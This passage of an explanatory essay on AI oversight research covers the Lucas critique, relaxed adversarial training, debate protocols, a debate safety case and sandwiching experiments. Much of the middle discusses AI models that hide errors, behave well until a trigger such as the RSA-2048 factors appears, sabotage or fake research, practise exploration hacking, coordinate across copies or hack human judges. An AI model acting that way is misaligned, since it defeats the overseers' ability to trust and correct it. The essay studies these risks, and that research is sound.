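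The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how this pattern could appear in the data without any lasting trade-off. In his example, producers see the price of their own goods but can't tell at once whether prices in general have risen too. When prices in general rise faster than producers expected, they partly mistake the rise for higher demand for their own goods and produce more.

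Suppose, with invented numbers, that producers expect 2% inflation and that output exceeds its trend by half of any surprise:

output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − 2%).

In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to many such years finds a stable relationship, but it doesn't show that permanent 4% inflation would keep output 1% higher. Producers would come to expect the higher inflation, so the expected rate in the equation would rise from 2% to 4% and output would return to trend. In Lucas's model, the multiplier can also change. The more the general price level fluctuates, the less producers treat a change in their own price as news about demand, and the less they respond to it.

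The resulting errors can be large. Lucas also considered a tax credit for investment, which earlier economists had analysed as if firms expected it to last. Firms that expect a credit to be brief have a reason to invest before it ends. Using plausible values for the cost of capital and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit could have about seven times the effect of one that firms expect to be permanent.

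Lucas accepted that the models gave good short-term forecasts, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, Method B's 90% may be an accurate measurement of how B performs on today's model but a bad prediction of what would happen if developers adopted B. In the notation of the max-min result, the test measures u(B, m), where m is how the model behaves after adapting to some earlier method. The developer needs u(B, m′), where m′ is how the model behaves after adapting to B.

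The critique applies even when interests are not opposed. The producers in Lucas's example are trying to judge their own market correctly, not to frustrate the government. A model could likewise invalidate an oversight result without any tendency to deceive, because training had shifted its behaviour towards whatever the new overseer rewards.

Lucas thought economists could still evaluate policies if the government followed a fixed rule that people understood. They could then hope to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule and predict the response to a different one. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". The equivalent for oversight would be to train models against several oversight methods and record how their behaviour changes with the method. Testing several methods on one fixed model would not show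 this.

Marcellino and Salmon (2002) report that some economists accepted the critique almost without question and built new kinds of model in response, while many others ignored it as irrelevant. The new models derived people's behaviour from the assumption that they choose optimally. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) objects that these models are just as vulnerable. Their supposedly fixed parameters are estimated on the assumption that everyone's plans are optimal and compatible with each other, and the estimates are wrong if that assumption fails. A similar objection applies to oversight. Theorems about debate, for example, predict how debaters behave by assuming that they play optimally. Researchers who assume that a model adapts perfectly, instead of assuming that it stays the same, still need to check how real models adapt.

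### When interests partly coincide

If two players' interests are not completely opposed, extra options can make both worse off. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players who can only cooperate get 3 points each. If they can also defect, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, and if both defect they get 1 each. Defecting gives a player more points whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

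The max-min result gives no prediction when both players gain an option, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. A variant shows that trouble can arise even if only the overseer gains one. Suppose a model can admit its errors or hide them. The overseer can use an admission just to correct the work, or also to penalise the model. Each cell of the table gives the overseer's payoff first and the model's second.

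| | Model admits errors | Model hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer only corrects | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Overseer also penalises | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the overseer can only correct errors, the model does better by admitting them, and both get a payoff of 3. If the overseer can also penalise the model, it gets a higher payoff by doing so, whether or not the model admits its errors. A model that has learned to expect this hides its errors, and both get 1. Adding the option to penalise raises the overseer's guaranteed payoff from 0 to 1, as the max-min result requires, but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 1.

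Rubinstein's exercises include the general version of this contrast. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. If a game of opposed interests has one, taking away one of a player's actions can't raise her equilibrium payoff, but in other games it can. So if the model is partly cooperative, an experiment with a restricted overseer may overstate how well a better equipped overseer would do.

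The overseer in the variant would gain from promising not to penalise admissions, but only if training led the model to rely on the promise. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will want to abandon it later. Sargent (2024), in *Critique and consequence*, uses the Lucas critique to explain this problem and the related question of when a government's plans are credible. Removing the option to penalise admissions would solve the problem in the example, because the overseer could no longer break its promise.

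### Relaxed problems in alignment theory

Alignment theorists use the same reasoning without running experiments, usually by giving one side more options than it would have in reality. An overseer that fails even with extra options would also fail without them, and one that succeeds against an opponent with extra options would also succeed against a weaker opponent.

Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* considers a plan in which an AI system observes people, infers what they want and helps them get it. To make the inference as easy as he can, Christiano assumes the system has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He argues that even this problem remains wide open.

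People make mistakes, and the table does not show which actions were mistakes. Suppose it shows a chess player giving away her queen. She may have blundered while trying to win, or she may have been losing to a child on purpose. A system that predicts her perfectly would only play as she does. To help her play better, it needs a theory of which moves were errors. Existing theories are simple, for example that people choose at random but favour better actions. Christiano regards them as adequate for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. Preferences are therefore only partially identified, because even unlimited data on behaviour leave more than one set of preferences possible.

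The argument from the easy problem to the real one assumes that the idealised system could do anything that a system with less data and computing power could do. But an upper bound also requires that the best available option fails, and Christiano claims only that nobody has found a good one. That supports his conclusion that more data and faster computers will not be enough without new ideas, but it does not prove that the problem is insoluble. The assumption could also fail if a real system had evidence that the table lacks, such as recordings of brain activity.

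A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a system could avoid the problem by protecting people's ability to choose for themselves whenever their preferences are unclear. Under this proposal, the system would succeed if it left people in control, even if it had not worked out what they wanted. Christiano's argument would still count against systems that have to outperform people by inferring their goals, but not against every way of making AI useful.

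The article *unbounded analysis* generalizes this reasoning and recommends working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before trying to solve it on a real computer. Its main example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a famous chess-playing machine must contain a hidden person, but he also claimed that no machine could ever play chess. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game, though no computer could run it. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

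This argument also depends on nesting, since every program that runs on a real computer would run on an unlimited one. If no program could solve the problem with unlimited computing power, none could solve it with less. Success with unlimited computing power does not carry over in the same way, as the 47 years show. Someone who can't describe a solution even for an unlimited computer has a different problem from someone who only lacks a fast enough one. According to *unbounded analysis*, the first person is confused about the nature of the work, as Poe was.

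The nesting is less secure when the problem includes another agent. Unlimited computing power would help an overseer check a model's work, but it would also help the model find arguments that mislead the overseer. If both sides gain options, W could move in either direction. An overseer might be unable to control an unlimited model but still be able to control a real one. The inference is safe for playing a perfect move in chess, because the computer's power doesn't change which moves are good, but for oversight it holds only if the extra power goes to the overseer alone.

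Some computer scientists distrust work of this kind because nobody can run the program to find its errors. *Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that unrealistic assumptions can remove the difficulty a researcher wanted to study. For example, theorists want to know how an AI system could safely approve a successor. The problem becomes trivial if they assume that the system can simulate the successor exactly. But the system would then have to be larger than the successor, which excludes the case that matters, where the successor is at least as capable as the system that approves it.

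Relaxed adversarial training applies the argument in the opposite direction, by strengthening the opponent. Christiano proposed the idea, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) developed it. It aims for a model that never behaves unacceptably, even in rare situations, though honest mistakes count as acceptable. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the misbehaviour. But the adversary can't construct every input that might arise later. For example, a deceptive model could behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The adversary could not produce those factors, but someone might publish them after the model's release.

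The relaxation lets the adversary describe a situation instead of constructing it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely the model would be to misbehave on it. The penalty is the product of the two, so estimates of 10% and 50% give a penalty of 5%. The adversary looks for the description with the highest penalty.

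Every concrete input has a description that fits it alone, so the relaxed adversary can do everything an ordinary adversary can and more. A model that behaves acceptably under every description would therefore behave acceptably on every input. This lower bound depends on the adversary finding descriptions under which the model misbehaves, so Christiano requires that it can easily find one if there is one. He also requires that a good model can easily pass. If the adversary could choose a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", every model might fail, and the bound would be valid but useless.

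Hubinger compares this with what ordinary testing can show. Suppose a model behaved acceptably in all n training steps, every step in training and deployment carries the same independent risk of an unacceptable act, and every level of risk was equally likely beforehand. Then the chance of at least one unacceptable act in m deployment steps is m ÷ (n + m + 1). After a million training steps, this is about 0.1% for a thousand deployment steps and about 50% for a million. The calculation fails if the model can tell deployment from training and behave differently, which is the case that relaxed adversarial training is meant to address.

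One reader objected that proposing an example is usually harder than checking one. The adversary has to think of the dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it comes. The reader reports that Hubinger pointed to a model that has no plan to misbehave but would form one if it had more time or information. Apart from that case, the reader suggested, a model may be able to misbehave in a situation only if it has already thought of that situation. An adversary that can see inside the model would then have an easier job.

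Another reader warned that penalising visible misbehaviour might teach a model to hide it. Hubinger answered that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, and that it could enforce some easily verified property that rules deception out. This answer and the first reader's suggestion both assume that the overseer can tell what is happening inside the model. Hubinger calls transparency the core problem and concludes that the approach has little chance of working without a good enough transparency method.

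## What do theorems about ideal debaters say about trained ones?

The theory of debate also deals with a relaxed problem, which is to determine what questions a debate would settle if perfect players replaced the trained models and a judge who makes no mistakes replaced the people. Perfect play strengthens both honest and dishonest debaters, so the max-min result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well debate between trained models would work. Theorists have had to weaken the assumptions one at a time to see which conclusions still hold.

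### Perfect debaters and a limited judge

The judge in the original theorem works in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model supplies an answer with evidence, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. The class PSPACE contains NP and consists of every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game with a limited number of moves.

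*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof uses the standard fact that every such problem is equivalent to a game with polynomially many moves, which the first player can win exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters play the game and the judge scores the final position.

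Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater called Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half where her count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
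| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up, then checks whether 15 is prime. It isn't, because 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six, all her counts could have been right and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds are enough for a range of 2^100 numbers.

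The judge has so little to do because Bob does the hard part, which is working out which half is wrong. He needs the true counts for that, and no practical computer could find them for very large ranges. The theorem also lets the researcher choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas real debates have to use human judges as they are. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only".

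### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, a problem that can arise when debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into steps so that both debaters know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

Suppose Alice claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice argues that nothing between 2 and the number's square root divides it, and splits this range in half as before. Exactly one half contains a factor, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has a 50% chance of being right in each round, and there are more than 1,600 rounds. After one wrong guess, he is disputing a true claim,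 and Alice wins. The judge could run the quick test too in this case, but most disputes can't be settled that way.

Bob would factor the number if he had unlimited computing power, so limiting both debaters equally does more harm to the honest one. The problem also occurs in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

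One answer was doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and the dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A model defending a large program would have to document how and why every part of it works. An argument six levels deep, in which each claim rests on ten others, would have a million claims at the lowest level.

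### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate again follows a single path through the argument, but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the factoring example, Alice might divide the range into 1,000 parts and claim that each contains no factor. Bob could assign each claim a 99.9% probability, which is compatible with exactly one being false. Alice can't factor the number either, so she can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

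Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins against any Bob, however powerful, if she can divide her claim into subclaims that she can solve and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the truth of the conclusion. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who wins on average across questions without needing much more computing power than she does.

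Alice's list of 1,000 ranges is not stable, because one false entry overturns the conclusion. She would lose with this argument even if the number were prime, so she would have to find a stable one to win. The overseer gets fewer useful answers when arguments are unstable, but the guarantee against false answers does not depend on stability.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how that version defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors of the July 2026 revision, found and repaired the error. Stability may also be hard to achieve in practice. One method is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but the judge cannot verify that the pieces are independent. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, argues that a prover could supply evidence that passes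 every available check but is still correlated enough to make the vote unreliable. Its author does not work on debate and did not have a specialist check the argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee for the same class of problems, so that it holds for every question and not just on average. Bob's best strategy also no longer depends on Alice's. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

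Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of catching her. If she had said 50, a single wrong paper could have changed the result, and his chance might have been only one in 50.

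The chances multiply when subclaims have subclaims of their own. With a one in four chance at each of five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim. A 95% chance of exposing it would take about 3,000 debates, each ending in a human judgement. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion judgements needed to check every branch, but still a lot for one question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it.

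### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to all-powerful debaters and defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right answer. In the paper's protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, which are the step's two inputs and its output. The total is 23 bits for a computation of a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

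According to one theorem about debate, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing fixed advice for each question length.

The 23 bits and the 3,000 human judgements differ mostly because the results rest on different assumptions. Reading 23 bits is enough if Bob can always find the wrong step and the judge follows a known procedure that Alice can write out. Li and colleagues assume that Bob may be unable to tell which subclaim is false, and that nobody can look inside human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading so few bits would be enough with limited debaters or with an opaque judge such as a language model.

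### Judges with predictable errors

None of these theorems protects against a judge who gets the final question wrong. As Irving explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the theory assumes a process that would give a safe answer if anyone had the time and resources to run it in full, with people answering every question at the ends of the argument. Debate is a shortcut to the same answer. If people's errors would make the full process go wrong, even a perfect debate may reproduce the mistake.

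Suppose people misjudge 1% of final questions. If the debaters cannot predict which ones, about 1% of debates end with a wrong verdict. But if Alice knows what people get wrong, she can build her argument so that its false part rests on one of those questions, and she may win nearly every time. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this judge hacking in a 2026 paper. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and suggests that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

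A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows both the benefit of strong play and this danger. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one announced in advance. Both chose their moves by extensive search, which approximates perfect play. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The remaining errors were concentrated on a few digits, more so than with random pixels, because it was especially easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9.

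*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained human judges are prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning. It also points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, votes weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference, and when most of a panel shared a false belief, majority voting preserved it. The debaters defended assigned statements rather than searching for claims that would fool the jury. The results therefore measure how juries perform on average, but the theory requires them to withstand the most damaging argument available.

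### What the theorems bound

| Protocol | Debaters | Judge | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Unlimited computing power | Error-free polynomial-time algorithm | The right answer to any PSPACE problem under optimal play |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Polynomial for the honest side, possibly exponential for the dishonest side | Efficient procedure that can consult human judgement | A win for the honest side, if the debaters can write out the full argument |
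| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Limited, with Bob needing somewhat more computing power than Alice | Polynomial-time procedure that can consult human judgement | A win for an honest Alice with a stable argument, and for an honest Bob on average |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, 2026 | Limited, with Bob needing to understand only the argument's structure | Human judgement on one final question per debate | A win for an honest Alice with a stable argument, and a minimum chance of catching any false claim |
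| Debate query complexity, 2026 | Unlimited computing power | Fixed procedure that reads a few bits | The right answer to any PSPACE/poly problem with very little reading |

Each guarantee describes what a debater could achieve with the right strategy. It gives developers a reason to expect honest answers from models that have learned to play well, but it does not show that training will produce such models. If Bob has not learned to sample subclaims properly, Alice may win by lying even under rules that should make her lose in theory. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters, think judge hacking is probably the default result unless developers restrict the players.

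The impossibility result of Li and colleagues may not apply in practice either. It shows that every protocol with too few queries fails for some pattern of human judgement. Actual human judgement may be regular enough for a protocol to exploit, though nobody has shown how.

### From theorem to deployed system

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking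 results. The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. A proof can show that efficient debaters in equilibrium exist, but not that training has produced them. If further training brings little improvement, the models may have settled on a mediocre strategy, or they may be exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never try a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. One proposed check is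 to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

The claim about wrong answers needs more than a theorem about the protocol, because it also requires that the full argument, with every branch explored, lead to the truth. Some true conclusions rest on experience that is hard to put into steps, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising. An argument for a false conclusion can also look sound because a term changes its meaning between subclaims, which prover-estimator debate does not penalise. The systematic errors of the human judges, and of the AI model that stands in for them during most of training, must also be small. Developers could measure human errors in trial debates on mathematics, but the results might not apply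 to questions without known answers.

Buhl and colleagues propose keeping the error rate low in deployment by continuing to debate the model's answers and actions and regularly retraining it. This works only if the model cannot do serious damage before the next update. If a few errors could be catastrophic, developers would need separate evidence that a model that behaves well in training will not act differently later.

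The last claim depends on both the number of errors and how they are distributed. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If errors were independent, sabotage would succeed in about one run in nine million. But a model that made no errors in nine runs and ten in the next would have the same average error rate, and it could sabotage one run in ten. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the model to coordinate its errors in this way, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that resetting may not prevent it, because copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

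## Does success on questions with known answers carry over to real oversight?

A safety case for debate would rest partly on error rates that developers measure on questions with known answers, such as math problems. Nearly every oversight experiment uses such questions. Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. They used a static model and scored participants against the answers in existing datasets.

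### People with an unreliable assistant

Ten people took part, five on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to search. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant and then a different 100 without it. The assistant was a language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Participants could question it however they liked, and reset the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

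Bowman and colleagues left one person out of the results for each task, so the human figures are for four people.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

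On its own, the assistant did best when it reasoned through each question 20 times and answered from the reasoning that a reward model rated highest. People with the assistant beat this by about ten points on both tasks, which closed 40% of the gap to the experts on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. With only 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on the average gain could be as wide as 13 points either way, but the gains over people alone were larger, at 18 and 28 points.

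The expert figures are less reliable because the experiment used dataset answers in place of experts. The MMLU figure is another team's guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who read without a time limit. Nobody measured how well experts could have done with the same assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the participants and how much from the assistant.

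### The two people left out

In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY. Sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but these two beat the assistant's best result without its help. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but they thought the two were just unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

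Neither the paper nor its appendices give these two people's scores with the assistant. The average gain for all five people is therefore only partially identified. On MMLU, the five averaged 62.6% unaided. If x is the fifth person's score with the assistant, in percent, the average gain is

(4 × 75.4 + x) ÷ 5 − 62.6 = x ÷ 5 − 2.2 points.

The same calculation for QuALITY gives x ÷ 5 + 4.8.

| Assumption about the fifth person's score with the assistant | Average gain on MMLU | Average gain on QuALITY |
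|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 to +17.8 | +4.8 to +24.8 |
| At least 25%, the score expected from guessing | +2.8 to +17.8 | +9.8 to +24.8 |
| At least as high as unaided | +14.6 to +17.8 | +22.6 to +24.8 |

Without any assumption, the data do not establish that the assistant helped the five people on MMLU. It is enough to assume that the fifth person scored more than about 11%, which is a very weak assumption. The last assumption is less safe than it looks, because someone who scores 84% alone could easily lose points by deferring to an assistant that scores 57%.

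The average gains for four people, 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY, are above every range in the table. The fifth person on each task could have gained at most 16 points on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY, so leaving them out raised both averages, whatever they would have scored.

Whether an experiment should exclude people who know more than the model depends on the setting it is meant to represent. Overseers of superhuman AI will not know more than the model, so an experiment about them should exclude such people. But a developer who hires ordinary reviewers will get a few who know more than the model about some subjects. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these people makes it harder to notice when assistance fails to help.

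### How strong is "nearly as strong"?

Participants could not inspect or retrain the assistant, which gives some support to the claim by Bowman and colleagues that success with a static model is nearly as strong as success in full sandwiching. If this had been the only difference from the target setting, the participants' score would have been a lower bound.

But this assistant was also cooperative. Its mistakes weren't selected to be hard for participants to notice, and it usually accepted their corrections, sometimes even incorrect ones. Participants achieved 75.4% with its help, and a deceptive model might have lowered that figure considerably.

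Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, an advantage real overseers would lack. This seems to have taught them little about the subject matter. Five of the eight did better in the second half of the assisted questions than in the first, but the average improvement was only 0.7%. Any lasting benefit would also have raised their unaided scores, since they answered the unaided questions afterwards. But participants could have learned from the feedback, within a few questions, which ways of questioning the assistant worked. In full sandwiching, non-experts must decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues accept that showing the answers removed this difficulty.

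The argument's other step, training the model on the answers people reach with its help, would require people to know which answers to trust. When the combined vote was at the scale's maximum confidence, nominally 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. If a developer trained the model on only these most confident answers, about one in five of those from MMLU would still be wrong.

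One participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked the assistant about each style in a new conversation, as other participants recommended. The assistant consistently rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic leadership. Looking for contradictions does not expose a mistake that a model makes every time.

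The claim of near-equal strength depends on people getting the right behaviour "reliably and confidently". Participants did not manage this, and Bowman and colleagues do not think their results justify using the method on more capable systems. If participants had succeeded, the claim would be reasonable for a model that is trying to help but still unsupported for one that isn't.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

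On MMLU, the participants and the assistant scored the same when each worked alone, but they probably knew different things. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and his co-authors reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger difference. Participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't, but longer conversations could also mean that the questions were harder.

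A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. People who score 57.2% on four-option questions by guessing whenever they don't know the answer must know about 43% of the answers. If they deferred to the assistant on the other 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score about 76% overall. They actually scored 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people know exactly what they know and that the assistant does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. Both assumptions favor the strategy, so participants may have done some useful checking too.

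For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the 76.8% that participants achieved. Participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and search the story for it, and the length of the conversation had no clear relationship with accuracy. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's work, at least when they have a text to check it against.

Recchia and his co-authors then ran an experiment on subjects where people were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants also received the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in the earlier experiment. Their accuracy rose from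 about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the assistant's original answers.

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the assistant got wrong. In 20 of these cases the assistant had changed its answer, and in 40 the participants had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer from its replies. But they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers, so they lost more correct answers than they gained. The half of the participants who first read the assistant's arguments for both options did better than the others when the assistant was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

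In a second study, *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Those with suggestions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. Searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. The paper attributes this to confirmation bias, since any finding that supported part of the answer may have increased people's trust in the whole.

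Another ten people used the web without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Much better research was therefore possible, so the study is good evidence of how typical reviewers behave but not of the best people can do.

### When the AI knows more

Human-AI complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations usually beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, which is the situation scalable oversight is about.

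In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and a newer model, GPT-5-mini, could do better together than either could alone. They recruited more than 420 people without specialist expertise and drew questions from nine datasets, including three about detecting deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. They then replaced the AI's answers with people's answers when the AI seemed unsure. The best version of this rule scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

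People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore have scored about 78%, but nobody could identify those questions in advance. On the deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Choosing by confidence therefore failed where it mattered most, because people could have helped on these datasets. On one of the three, they slightly outscored the AI, 83.3% to 81.7%, partly by noticing attempts at manipulation that it missed.

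Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. If overseers improve mainly by agreeing with the AI's correct answers, they add little protection against its incorrect ones.

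In another form of help, the AI split each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on difficult QuALITY questions but did not improve deception detection. The AI had split conversations by subject, for example into questions about gardening advice, and none of its questions covered whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

These studies differ from the 2022 experiment in their participants, questions and interfaces as well as their models, so they don't isolate the effect of a more capable AI. They do show that the earlier gain depended on conditions that wouldn't hold when people oversee superhuman AI. The ten-point lead was over an assistant that knew no more than its users, so people might add less than that to one that knows far more than they do.

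### From easy questions to hard ones

If people cannot reliably label hard questions, developers could train a model only on easy ones and hope that it also improves on the hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it with the share of the supervision gap recovered:

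(Easy − Unsupervised) ÷ (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms are scores on hard questions, from a model trained on easy questions, a model trained on hard ones, and a model with no training examples. If these models score 58%, 60% and 50%, the share is (58 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50), or 80%.

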